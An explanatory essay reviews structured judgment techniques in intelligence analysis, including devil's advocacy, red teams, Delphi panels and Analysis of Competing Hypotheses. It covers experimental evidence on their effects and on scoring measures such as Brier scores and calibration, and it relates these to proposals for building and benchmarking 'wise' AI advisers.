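# What intelligence analysis and structured judgment techniques teach about building wise AI

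## The techniques, and what counts as better judgment

Intelligence analysis means drawing conclusions about foreign governments, armies and armed groups from information that is incomplete, ambiguous and sometimes deliberately false. Analysts cannot run experiments on an adversary, and they often learn late, or never, whether they were right. Since the 1940s, intelligence services and their advisers have therefore tried to improve judgment through procedures such as checklists, official critics, anonymous polls of experts and inquiries after disasters.

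Much of this began with individuals who had run into a particular problem. Sherman Kent, a historian who joined American intelligence during the Second World War, asked colleagues what odds they attached to the words "serious possibility" in a 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet Union would invade Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 1-to-4 to 4-to-1. Richards Heuer of the CIA came to the subject through the case of Yuri Nosenko, a Soviet defector. Heuer thought American intelligence had hardly tried to find innocent explanations for suspicious events in the case. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), who tell both stories in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that Heuer's remedies spread across agencies, and then across countries, because prestigious insiders endorsed them, although no one had shown that they worked. A 2004 American law made their use compulsory.

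### Five families of technique

A structured analytic technique is a written, step-by-step procedure that makes an analyst's reasoning visible, in the hope of reducing error. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, sorts these techniques into diagnostic ones, which expose assumptions and arguments, contrarian ones, which challenge current thinking, and imaginative ones, which generate new scenarios. In Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), the analyst scores each piece of evidence against several hypotheses and favours the one with the least evidence against it. ACH mainly targets confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit what one already believes. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses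 evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) points out that this bias has several parts. People may neglect rival explanations, keep a belief after its supporting evidence has been discredited, or watch only for future signs that would prove them right.

A devil's advocate is a person, unit or AI system assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not it believes the argument. The name comes from a Catholic office of the late sixteenth century, whose holder collected every possible argument against a candidate for sainthood. American intelligence officials considered the idea after failing to foresee the Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. In the CIA's *Instituting Devils Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, James Marchio recounts that the director, William Colby, wanted an "automatic challenge" to the consensus. Officials studied the idea for a year, but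 no decision to adopt it followed. The aim was to counter groupthink, a mostly unnoticed preference for agreement that discourages members of a group from voicing other interpretations. Some of the officials consulted in 1974 thought that a person known to be playing a part drifts towards extreme positions. Authentic dissent, which comes from a person who actually holds the minority view, avoids that problem but can't be assigned.

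A red team is a group that attacks a plan or assessment, or acts as the adversary would. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) calls a team that plays the adversary a "red cell", but acknowledges that people often confuse the two terms. Playing the adversary counters mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would behave as one's own would, while attacking a plan counters overconfidence, which is greater certainty than one's accuracy warrants. *Metacognition about the past and future*, a psychological study of how people rate their own performance, measures overconfidence as average confidence minus average accuracy.

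Delphi panels deal with group pressure by replacing the meeting with anonymous questionnaires. Experts answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. A statistic from the last round, such as the median, represents the group's opinion. In *The Delphi Method*, the RAND mathematician Norman Dalkey (1969) listed the problems this avoids: the influence of whoever talks most, discussion that serves personal interests instead of the question at hand, and pressure to conform. Opinions usually converge over the rounds, as Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, but a panel can converge on a false answer.

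A post-mortem is an inquiry after a failure into why it happened and what should change. The surprise attacks on Israel in 1973 and 2023 and the mistaken American estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002 all led to such inquiries. Post-mortems are prone to hindsight bias. *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), a report by the US National Research Council, describes how even experts exaggerate what they would have known beforehand. Investigators may also concentrate on one part of the problem. According to a RAND report on analysts' tradecraft, the post-mortems after September 11 rightly focused on relations between the CIA and the FBI, but analysis had been central too. In a premortem, which takes place before the event, a team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the reasons.

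Whether a technique helps depends partly on whether its users make the error it is meant to correct. Dhami and colleagues tested 62 Dutch military analysts for confirmation bias, and most did not show it. Mandel and Tetlock cite studies in which intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, meaning that events the analysts called likely happened more often than their stated odds implied. Warning such analysts against overconfidence would make their forecasts worse. Mandel and Tetlock also complain that intelligence services worry about bias and ignore noise, the unsystematic variation that occurs when different analysts, or one analyst on different days, read the same evidence differently. A procedure with many loosely defined steps may add noise.

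### A neighbour's troops

Suppose a neighbouring state moves 40,000 soldiers to the border and announces an exercise. An analyst puts the chance of an attack at 10%. Three weeks later the soldiers go home. The forecast was good, but did it show good judgment?

The first thing to check is whether the question fits the decision. The defence minister asked whether this was an exercise, but must decide whether to call up the reserves. If a call-up costs one twentieth of the loss it would avert in an attack, it is worth doing whenever the chance of attack is above 5%. An analyst's report that this is "probably an exercise" can be correct and still mislead the minister, because it doesn't show whether the chance of attack is above that threshold.

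The neighbour might instead be bluffing to win a concession, or might itself fear an attack. In a CIA report of October 3, 1973, three days before the war began, a Syrian officer said that Syria was massing troops because it was afraid of Israel.

Weighing evidence is harder than collecting it. The National Research Council notes that a country may put its forces on alert because it plans to attack or because it hopes to prevent an attack, so ten more reports of alerts may barely help the analyst decide which is true. A report is useful if it would be much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose that armies send blood supplies to border hospitals before 80% of attacks but only 10% of exercises. A report of blood supplies then multiplies the odds of attack by eight, from 1:9 to 8:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 47%. If someone checks and finds no blood supplies,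 the probability instead falls from 10% to about 2.4%.

Those two numbers lie on opposite sides of the minister's 5% threshold, so the most valuable thing the analyst could do that week was notice that nobody had asked about the hospitals. Decision analysts use the term "value of information" for how much better a choice becomes once the chooser knows some further fact. The analyst could also have told the minister about options between calling up the reserves and doing nothing, such as cancelling leave or asking to send observers. The score for the original forecast would not have reflected any of this.

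### How to score a judgment

Outcome measures are scores for the judgment or decision itself. For the accuracy of probabilities the usual one is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. For the analyst above:

(0.10 − 0)² = 0.01

Had the attack come, the score would have been (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. Lower is better, and somebody who says 50% every time earns 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, which is the point of the squaring. (Some researchers add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the figure for a yes-or-no question, so scores from different studies may not be comparable.)

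Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* explains that about 20% of the events forecasters put at 20% should happen. Measuring calibration takes a long run of forecasts, so a single warning about a border can't show whether an analyst is well calibrated. Good judgment also requires more than calibration. If a country is attacked one autumn in ten, an analyst who says 10% every autumn is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which year the attack will come.

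Forecasts by medical researchers illustrate both measures. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* compared the predictions of scientists running medical trials with the results. On average, the scientists gave their trials a 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% did. Their Brier score on that question was 0.52, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. On whether a trial would reach its main scientific goal, they scored 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. They could still tell promising trials from unpromising ones moderately well, which shows that they had some knowledge even though their probabilities were inaccurate.

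Coherence is the degree to which a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Suppose the analyst gives 60% to an exercise, 30% to a bluff and 25% to an attack, and exactly one of these must be true. The total is 115%, so at least one probability is too high, whatever the neighbour does. Coherence is therefore easy to check, because nobody has to wait for the event. By itself it is weak evidence of good judgment, since probabilities can add up to 100% and still be badly mistaken.

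The last outcome measure is the quality of the final choice, meaning whether the minister picked the best option given the aims and the facts available at the time. Experimenters can build tasks with a known best answer. Real choices are harder to judge because luck affects the outcome, and so does the warning itself. If the reserves mobilise and the neighbour abandons a planned attack in response, a correct warning looks like a false alarm.

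For these reasons, researchers also use process measures, which score how people reached a judgment. Breadth of hypotheses is the number of explanations or outcomes people considered. A long list can be padding, so it matters whether the additions are plausible. Measuring resistance to bias requires a task on which biased and sound reasoners would give different answers. Dhami and colleagues built one with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence. People who counted only the supporting items would choose hypothesis A, and those who also took account of the contrary items would choose B.

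In groups, it matters whether members use information that they don't all share. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that groups tend to spend more time on what everyone knows than on what only one member knows. For example, three officers may all have read the announcement of the exercise, while one has heard about the blood, another about cancelled leave and a third about bridging equipment. They may well spend the hour discussing the announcement. Psychologists reproduce this in hidden-profile tasks, where a group can identify the best option only if members share the facts that each holds alone.

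Finally, rated quality of reasoning is the grade readers give a report against set criteria. In *Better Together*, fifteen raters used the official American standards for analysis to grade 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable despite training, and only their pooled grades were dependable. The paper recommends at least three raters per report.

If people are told to list six hypotheses, a process measure can show that they listed more, but not whether the longer list led to a better decision. The choice of measure can also determine whether a technique appears to work. Artner and colleagues mention two experiments by Tetlock in which developing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Heuer and a co-author, Randolph Pherson, replied that intelligence services use scenarios to show policymakers several futures they might have to face, not to predict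 which one will happen. Both sides could be right, but anyone who defends a technique on grounds other than accuracy should name another measure on which it could fail.

Acceptance by users is separate from both kinds. A technique can't improve judgment if nobody uses it, and almost everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find structured techniques too slow. But popularity is a poor guide to value. Marchio reports in the CIA article that the 1974 study of devil's advocacy found managers most willing to accept the versions least likely to have any real effect.

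### Why builders of "wise AI" look here

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts offered $25,000 in prizes for essays on how to automate wisdom and philosophy. Cotton-Barratt's announcement, *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, described wisdom roughly as thinking that is "good at avoiding large-scale errors", and its opposite as a plan full of clever steps that no longer serve its purpose. It asked how to measure such thinking, and what proofs, audits or track record would let people correctly trust an AI system's advice. Intelligence services have faced similar versions of both questions with human advisers for decades.

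Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) made a more detailed proposal in *Imagining and building wise machines*, which Warwick Business School's *Coding wisdom* lists as a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They want developers to train AI systems in habits such as recognising the limits of their knowledge and seeking other perspectives, and to benchmark the result. Several of their ideas resemble techniques used in intelligence analysis. As an example of human wisdom, they describe a political consultant who imagines that the client has lost the election and asks why, which is a premortem. They also suggest that an AI system's reasoning should survive cross-examination by independently trained AI debaters before anyone relies on it, which is close to using a red team.

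Johnson and colleagues also insist that a benchmark must score the process as well as the outcome. Dalkey complained in 1969 that policy analysts invoke "wisdom" without standards of excellence, and suggested defining it as "opinion with charisma." Johnson and colleagues would supply the standards by giving models detailed dilemmas and having human raters, or other models whose scores agree with theirs, grade the reasoning on criteria fixed in advance. *Better Together* used nearly the same procedure and found that a single trained rater was not reliable enough, so a developer who trains a system against one grader risks teaching it that grader's tastes.

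## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in controlled experiments

Richards Heuer thought that most analysts start with the answer they suspect is right and then check whether the reports support it. The reports usually do, because most of the evidence for a favourite explanation fits its rivals too. Heuer's remedy was Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which he set out in a chapter of his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis and which became one of the best-known techniques in the field. A 2009 American government manual calls ACH "highly effective" when there is a lot of data to evaluate. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) points out that the manual cites no evidence for this.

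### Eight steps and a matrix

An analyst who follows Heuer's procedure does the following:

1. Bring together people with different outlooks and list every hypothesis worth considering.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including one's own assumptions and anything that ought to have appeared but has not.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with, inconsistent with or irrelevant to each hypothesis.
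4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and delete items that don't help to tell them apart.
5. Work down the columns and try to disprove each hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely, and the one with the most is probably the least likely.
6. Ask which few items the conclusion rests on, and what would follow if they were wrong or an adversary had planted them.
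7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not only the leading one.
8. Name future events that would show that the analysis was going wrong.

In step 1, Heuer wanted analysts to keep any hypothesis that merely lacks support. An adversary's deception should leave little sign if it is done well, so a lack of evidence for deception is a poor reason to rule it out.

In step 3, the analyst uses a matrix to check one report against every hypothesis, whereas most people take one hypothesis and gather what supports it. The analyst often finds that the report fits them all. Heuer compares such reports to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but gives a doctor little help in deciding which illness it is. He uses invented evidence to illustrate the method, asking whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. He marks a public statement by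 Saddam Hussein as consistent with every hypothesis, since Saddam might say one thing and do another. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful evidence, because Iraq would be more likely to send them if it were planning to retaliate.

Heuer counts only the minuses in step 5 because anyone can compile a long list of facts that fit a reasonable hypothesis, but one fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. He took this from the principle that scientists can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues reply that the principle suits universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence questions usually concern a particular case, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one contrary report seldom settles them.

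### Where the count and Bayes' rule disagree

Suppose hypothesis A starts with a probability of 0.8 and hypothesis B with 0.2. An analyst then receives two independent items of evidence, each with a probability of 0.4 if A is true and 0.6 if B is true. The analyst marks both as inconsistent with A only. A now has two inconsistencies and B has none, so ACH ranks B first.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives the opposite ranking. It multiplies the prior odds (the odds before the evidence came in) by how much likelier each item is under one hypothesis than under the other, as in the earlier calculation about blood supplies:

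(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 16 / 9

The evidence has lowered the probability of A from 80% to 64%, or odds of 16 to 9, so A is still nearly twice as likely as B. It would take four such items to make B more likely than A.

The count goes wrong here because it ignores the prior. B would still win even if a careful analyst followed Heuer's advice to list assumptions among the evidence. Whatever made A likely in the first place would get its own row, with a minus against B, but B would then have only one minus to A's two.

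The count also leaves out most of the strength of the evidence. If each item had a probability of 0.01 under A instead of 0.4, A's probability would fall to about 0.1%. The matrix would rank B first in both cases, and a minister who saw only the ranking could not tell a weak case against A from an overwhelming one. Analysts can mark a strong inconsistency as −2 and an ordinary one as −1, but nobody has said how strong an inconsistency must be to score −2. Mandel and colleagues imagine three analysts who agree that five items count weakly against A and that three count more strongly against B. The first scores the three items at −2 each, so B totals −6 to A's −5 and A ranks first. The second scores them at −1 each, so B totals −3 and ranks first. The third scores two at −2 and one at −1, which produces a tie.

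The scoring ignores evidence in favour of a hypothesis. In another example, hypothesis A scores +2 on four items and −2 on the fifth, while hypothesis B scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. B wins because only the negative scores count, even though just one item supports it, and only weakly.

Heuer anticipated some of this. He called the count a rough ranking, suggested that analysts could write probabilities in the cells, and told them, "You, not the matrix, must make the decision." In his view, an analyst who disagrees with the matrix has left something out of it and should add it. On this view, ACH is meant to widen thinking, not to compute probabilities. It gets analysts to spend time on explanations they would otherwise have dismissed, and it leaves a record that colleagues can check.

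This is a reasonable defence, and it means that accuracy alone would be an unfair test, but there is very little evidence for it. In most of the experiments below, the researchers supplied the hypotheses, so the experiments could not test whether ACH helps people think of new ones. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes one small project that did count the hypotheses people produced. Among the 27 junior engineers in it, those who used ACH did not consistently do better than those who used either of two other techniques.

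### Effects on confirmation bias

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the first experiment on whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, as it was designed to do. The researchers recruited 24 employees of a large research company, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, and asked them what caused the explosion that wrecked a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. Nobody has established the cause. The participants considered three explanations: the crew rammed the powder bags in too hard, static electricity set off the powder, or a gun captain planted a device. They read 60 items of evidence in four rounds of 15, and after each round divided 100 points among the three explanations. Twelve of them completed an ACH tutorial beforehand and filled in a matrix as they read.

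The researchers measured bias as the correlation between people's confidence in a hypothesis after one round and how strongly they thought the next round's evidence supported it. Everybody read the same evidence, so a strong correlation means that people's beliefs influenced how they interpreted it. The correlation was 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people with no experience of analysis, however, it was 0.19 with ACH and 0.77 without. Among former analysts it was higher with ACH (0.30) than without (0.18), but the difference was not significant.

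So ACH seemed to help novices but not analysts, who had shown less bias to begin with. This is the best evidence that ACH reduces confirmation bias, and it comes from comparing seven people with five. The design is also flawed because the ACH group rated each item on reading it, while the others rated all 60 at the end, when they already had a conclusion to defend. Cheikes and colleagues found no sign that the delay mattered, but they could check this only among the former analysts. Reviewers often cite a 2008 journal article by Lehner and colleagues for the same result, but it has the same title, four authors and number of participants as the Cheikes paper, so it should not count as a second experiment.

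In 2016, Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the Cabinet Office taught to British intelligence staff, and she published the results in 2019. Participants analyzed a disguised version of the intelligence on Saddam Hussein's biological and nuclear weapons. Seven participants were British intelligence staff and 39 were staff or students at King's College London, according to a reader's notes on the annotation website Hypothesis (2024). ACH had no significant effect on confirmation bias, or on the tendency to give evidence more or less weight because of when it arrives. Participants' judgment of a piece of information depended most on whether they thought somebody might be lying.

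In a larger trial, Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a case against a suspect and let them choose what further evidence to collect. Half had learned ACH, and half had only read about cognitive bias. Both groups chose more questions that might clear the suspect than questions that might incriminate him, and they reached similar views of his guilt. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix. If students already look for contrary evidence without ACH, the technique has little bias to remove.

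Dhami and colleagues (2024) tested the matrix itself by giving 161 people at a British university, mostly students, the same information as Heuer's matrix, as a matrix turned on its side so that each hypothesis had a row, or as plain text. On the test of confirmation bias described earlier, the sideways matrix made people less likely to count only the supporting items, but Heuer's matrix did not.

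About 66% of their Dutch military analysts, all of whom saw Heuer's layout, weighed the evidence on both sides, which is better than what ACH prescribes. Another 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as Heuer's rule requires. The researchers then changed how credible the sources were, in a way that should have changed the answer. Nearly all the analysts who weighed both sides switched, but only a third of those who relied on contrary evidence did, though there were just nine in that group.

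### Effects on accuracy and the use of evidence

An analyst can avoid confirmation bias and still be wrong. Researchers need problems with known answers to measure accuracy, and the earliest experiment to use them is the most favorable to ACH. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a January 2000 paper. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), reported that Folker found a significant advantage for ACH. Cheikes and colleagues read the result as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not to another.

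The most informative trial involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in ACH and then used it on a problem. The other half solved the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards. Mandel and colleagues reported the probabilities the analysts gave, and Dhami, Belton and Mandel examined their written workings.

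The problem concerned a man from an invented region with four tribes. The Acanda make up 5% of the population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. The analysts learned twelve facts about him, such as his age group and language, and what percentage of each tribe shared each characteristic. If the characteristics are independent, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he is Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda.

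The ACH group's probabilities were off by an average of 26 percentage points per tribe, compared with 21 for the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were compatible with anything from a 2-point advantage for ACH to an 11-point disadvantage. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 177% with ACH and 154% without it, a difference that could also be due to chance. The ACH group was no better at putting the tribes in the right order, which ACH's defenders say is its purpose. The trial therefore gives no sign that ACH improved accuracy and some weak signs that it made judgments worse.

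The results on the use of evidence are less one-sided.

| What the analysts did | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all twelve facts | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered which facts could tell the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached the conclusion that their own workings supported | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
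| Picked the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The first three rows show the results Heuer hoped for. Mandel and colleagues also asked all participants to rate how useful each fact was, and compared the ratings with a mathematical measure of usefulness. The correlation was 0.68 for participants who used ACH and 0.17 for those who didn't. This very large difference was the clearest benefit of ACH in the trial.

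Yet better ratings did not lead to better answers. Among analysts without ACH, those who rated the facts well made smaller errors, but in the ACH group, rating quality and error size were almost unrelated. Mandel and colleagues suspect that working across the rows teaches people which facts matter, and that adding up the minuses then wastes what they have learned. They call this explanation speculative and want the finding replicated.

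The fourth row shows a clearer drawback. Someone who reasoned perfectly from the twelve facts but forgot the population shares would choose the Acanda, narrowly ahead of the Conda. The Acanda are the least likely tribe because there are so few of them. The eight steps do not include considering how common each possibility is, and 22 of the 25 analysts who used ACH did not consider it.

The 25 analysts using ACH followed it only partly. All of them drew a matrix, but only five ranked the tribes by inconsistent evidence alone, while nineteen added up the evidence on both sides. Just one applied the scoring rule consistently to all the facts. When they named future events to watch for, they were no more likely to name ones that would prove them wrong than ones that would prove them right. Of the 25 analysts without ACH, 14 drew a matrix like Heuer's on their own, so the two groups differed less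 than their labels suggest.

The trial tested what happens when an intelligence service teaches ACH for half a day and then asks analysts to use it, which is what a manager deciding on training needs to know. A defender could still say that it did not test ACH itself. The rule the analysts dropped is the one that conflicts with Bayes' rule, so they may have done better by ignoring it. Dhami, Belton and Mandel mention army intelligence officers in an earlier study who resisted using ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

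The more serious objection is that real problems don't come with four ready-made hypotheses and exact percentages. Both articles argue that if ACH fails on a tidy problem, there is no reason to expect it to work on a messy one. That argument is convincing for the adding-up rule but much less so for the rest of ACH, because a tidy problem can't test the benefits Heuer claimed, such as thinking of an explanation nobody had considered or spotting a deception. The researchers in the trial even ruled out deception by telling analysts that the man had taken a truth serum.

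Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried to meet part of this objection. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and gave them six cases of graffiti, each the work of either a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was vague, as intelligence often is. Participants might read in a background check that the suspect was "likely" to be a street artist, and two informants were graded with the letters and numbers that NATO uses for reliability and credibility.

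Such cases have no correct answer, so the experiment measured coherence instead of accuracy. Participants first said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade, and the researchers calculated what those numbers implied. Suppose a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, and expects a weak informant to be right 55% of the time and a strong one 95%. The check finds that the suspect is likely a street artist, and the weak informant agrees, which raises the probability from 75% to about 79%. The strong informant then says the suspect is in a gang, which lowers the probability of a street artist to about 16%. A coherent participant should give an answer close to 16%.

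Participants gave probabilities that added up to more than 100% and stayed much too close to 50-50, whether or not they used ACH. The researchers also included pairs of cases that were mirror images, with "gang member" and "street artist" swapped. The probabilities given by people who used ACH differed by 22 percentage points on average between the two cases in a pair, compared with 18 for the others, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. That should discourage a service that adopts ACH to make its analysts more consistent. In the matrix, participants also weighted evidence they considered worthless about a third as heavily as conclusive evidence. However, they had read only one introductory slide on ACH before starting, so this was a test of beginners.

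Karvetski and Mandel also describe a related 2020 experiment they ran with Irwin. Participants gave probabilities before and after using ACH, and their probabilities were less coherent afterwards. They tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap easier to see. Averages of several people's answers were more accurate before ACH than after.

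*Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) counts six experiments on ACH, reported in seven articles, up to October 2024. It concludes that ACH as a whole has little or no benefit and may do harm, though parts of it might be useful, and it advises intelligence services not to make it compulsory. Mandel worked on three of the six experiments as well as the review. The other three, by Cheikes, Whitesmith, Maegherman and their colleagues, also found no dependable benefit.

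### What did help: adjusting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues got much better results by adjusting the British analysts' probabilities afterwards instead of changing how the analysts worked. They first made each analyst's probabilities coherent, then averaged them across analysts.

For the first step, suppose an analyst gives the Acanda 30%, the Bango 40%, the Conda 50% and the Dengo 40%. These add up to 160%, which is 60 points too high. The closest set of numbers that adds up to 100% comes from taking 15 points off each, which leaves 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. The calculation is slightly more complicated if that would push a number below zero. The correct answers are 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, so the adjustment reduces the analyst's average error from 15 points to 8.5.

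A second analyst says 20%, 25%, 75% and 40%. These also add up to 160%, with an average error of 15 points, and the same adjustment gives 5%, 10%, 60% and 25%, with an average error of 7 points. Averaging the two adjusted sets gives 10%, 17.5%, 47.5% and 25%, which is off by only 3 points on average. After the adjustment, one analyst was too low on the Conda and the other too high, so their errors largely cancelled out. Averaging without the adjustment would have left the average error at 15 points, because both analysts had originally put every tribe too high. Averaging first and then adjusting would give the same result here.

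In the real data, adjustment cut the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted estimates cut it to 9, a total reduction of 61%. Most of the gain from averaging came from adding the second and third analysts. Giving more weight to analysts whose original numbers were more coherent didn't help, and dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better than the subtraction above. Adjustment helped the ACH group most. Once everyone's numbers added up to 100%, the two groups were about equally accurate, which suggests that any harm ACH did came mainly from inflating the totals.

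These accuracy results are less impressive than they may seem. Someone who knew nothing and answered 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after adjustment. Averaging pulls extreme answers towards the middle, and Mandel and colleagues found that it reduced the error of randomly generated numbers by about as much as it reduced the analysts' error. But the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than answering 25% for every tribe. Larger groups also came steadily closer to the correct order of the four tribes, which never happened with random numbers, so the analysts knew something that none of them expressed well individually.

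Adjustment and averaging need no training, and software can do both instantly. But neither gives a minister reasons for the final figure or adds a hypothesis that every analyst has missed.

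## Efforts to improve the reasoning in intelligence reports

Policymakers must decide from a written report what to believe and how far to trust it, because they rarely see the analyst's matrix or table of probabilities. Since the early 2000s, the American government has set standards for these reports and paid for software that lets groups write them together and for AI that comments on drafts.

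The standards followed two failures: the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons. The 2004 law that required structured techniques also created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. Training in the techniques then spread. According to Artner and colleagues, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) taught four of them to all new analysts, and RAND helped Marine Corps intelligence develop 28 structured methods for battlefield problems.

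### Standards and graders

In 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for finished reports. Analysts must:

- describe the quality and reliability of their sources
- say how uncertain or confident they are
- separate the evidence from their own assumptions and judgments
- consider alternatives where appropriate
- show why the subject matters to US national security
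- argue logically
- stay consistent with earlier reports, or explain what has changed
- be accurate

A later version added a ninth standard, on charts and other visual material.

Most of these measure process, so a report could meet the first seven and still be wrong. ODNI and individual agencies regularly grade samples of reports, but Artner and colleagues found that the graders do not try to assess accuracy. Grading accuracy would require knowing the right answer, and it would tend to favor analysts who were given easy questions.

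The other standards are hard to grade too, which is why *Better Together*, whose raters used this directive, recommended pooling several raters' grades. The gain from pooling depends on reliability, the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between reports and not from differences between raters. If one rater's grades have reliability r, the average of k raters' grades has a reliability of

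kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r were 0.4, for example, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of 0.67, and the average of fifteen would have a reliability of 0.91. The problems in *Better Together* contained all the information needed to solve them, so real reports are probably harder to grade.

Averaging raters' grades removes only the errors they don't share. If they all mistake fluent writing for sound reasoning, the average will be reliable but wrong. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the American intelligence services, saw this problem when it asked researchers for ways to score reports. It wanted to know how each method would distinguish the quality of the reasoning from the quality of the writing.

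### How often analysts use the techniques

Artner and colleagues compared reports written with structured techniques to reports written without them. They read 63 reports and looked for techniques the analysts had used openly.

| Reports | Number | Openly used a technique | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments, two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), assumptions check, Team A/Team B, indicators |
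| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if" exercise, indicators |
| DIA and CIA papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming, indicators, historical analogies |

In an assumptions check, analysts write down what their conclusion takes for granted and look for evidence against it. In Team A/Team B, two groups argue for rival conclusions. Indicators are events to watch for. In a "what if" exercise, analysts assume that something has happened and work out how it could have happened.

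Analysts openly used a structured technique in 18 of the 63 reports, or 29%. They may have used others without saying so, but Artner and colleagues thought this unlikely for most of the CIA papers, since nearly all of them included a note on how the analysts had done the research. Ten of the 18 reports used scenarios, and none openly used analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the technique that experimenters have studied in most detail.

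Analysts who used structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. Most of the others described one future, usually a continuation of current trends, and did not question the assumptions behind it. Reports that used the techniques were clearly better on the standard for considering alternatives, and somewhat better at separating assumptions from judgments and at arguing logically. They were no better at describing sources or stating confidence. Artner and colleagues did not check whether any of the reports turned out to be accurate.

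The comparison can't show that the techniques caused the difference, and Artner and colleagues present it only as a pilot for larger studies. Analysts chose when to use a technique, and all 18 of these reports dealt mainly with open questions about the future. A question like whether a government will survive invites more answers than one about a missile's range. The reviewers also knew which reports used techniques when they judged them. The main finding is also partly true by definition, because an analyst who writes scenarios has to describe more than one outcome.

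Even so, the difference matters to readers. Any analyst could have added a paragraph on how the main forecast might fail, but few of those working without a technique did. If analysts write that paragraph only when they are required to produce scenarios, the requirement has some value.

The reports were less successful at showing their reasoning, which is supposed to be a main benefit of the techniques. Most of the scenario papers in the 2013 sample did not explain where the scenarios came from, and the events they told readers to watch for were sometimes described too vaguely to detect. The CIA's Team A/Team B paper did not say whether the two teams really disagreed or were only playing parts. Artner and colleagues also doubted that senior officials would read several opposing arguments without a clear conclusion. The intelligence community did not fund a larger study.

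Stephen Coulthart's dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, looked at why analysts do or don't use the techniques. Coulthart surveyed 80 analysts at one American agency and interviewed 15 of them. One in three said they never used the techniques, despite the 2004 law. Analysts who had received training were more likely to use them (a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is the maximum). So were analysts who thought the techniques valuable, but that correlation was weaker (0.23) and only just statistically significant.

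In the survey, time pressure made no detectable difference to whether analysts used the techniques, which is surprising given the common complaint that they are too slow. The complaint could still be true if nearly all analysts are short of time, because time pressure would then vary too little to explain who uses the techniques. But the survey suggests that saving analysts time may not be enough to change what they do.

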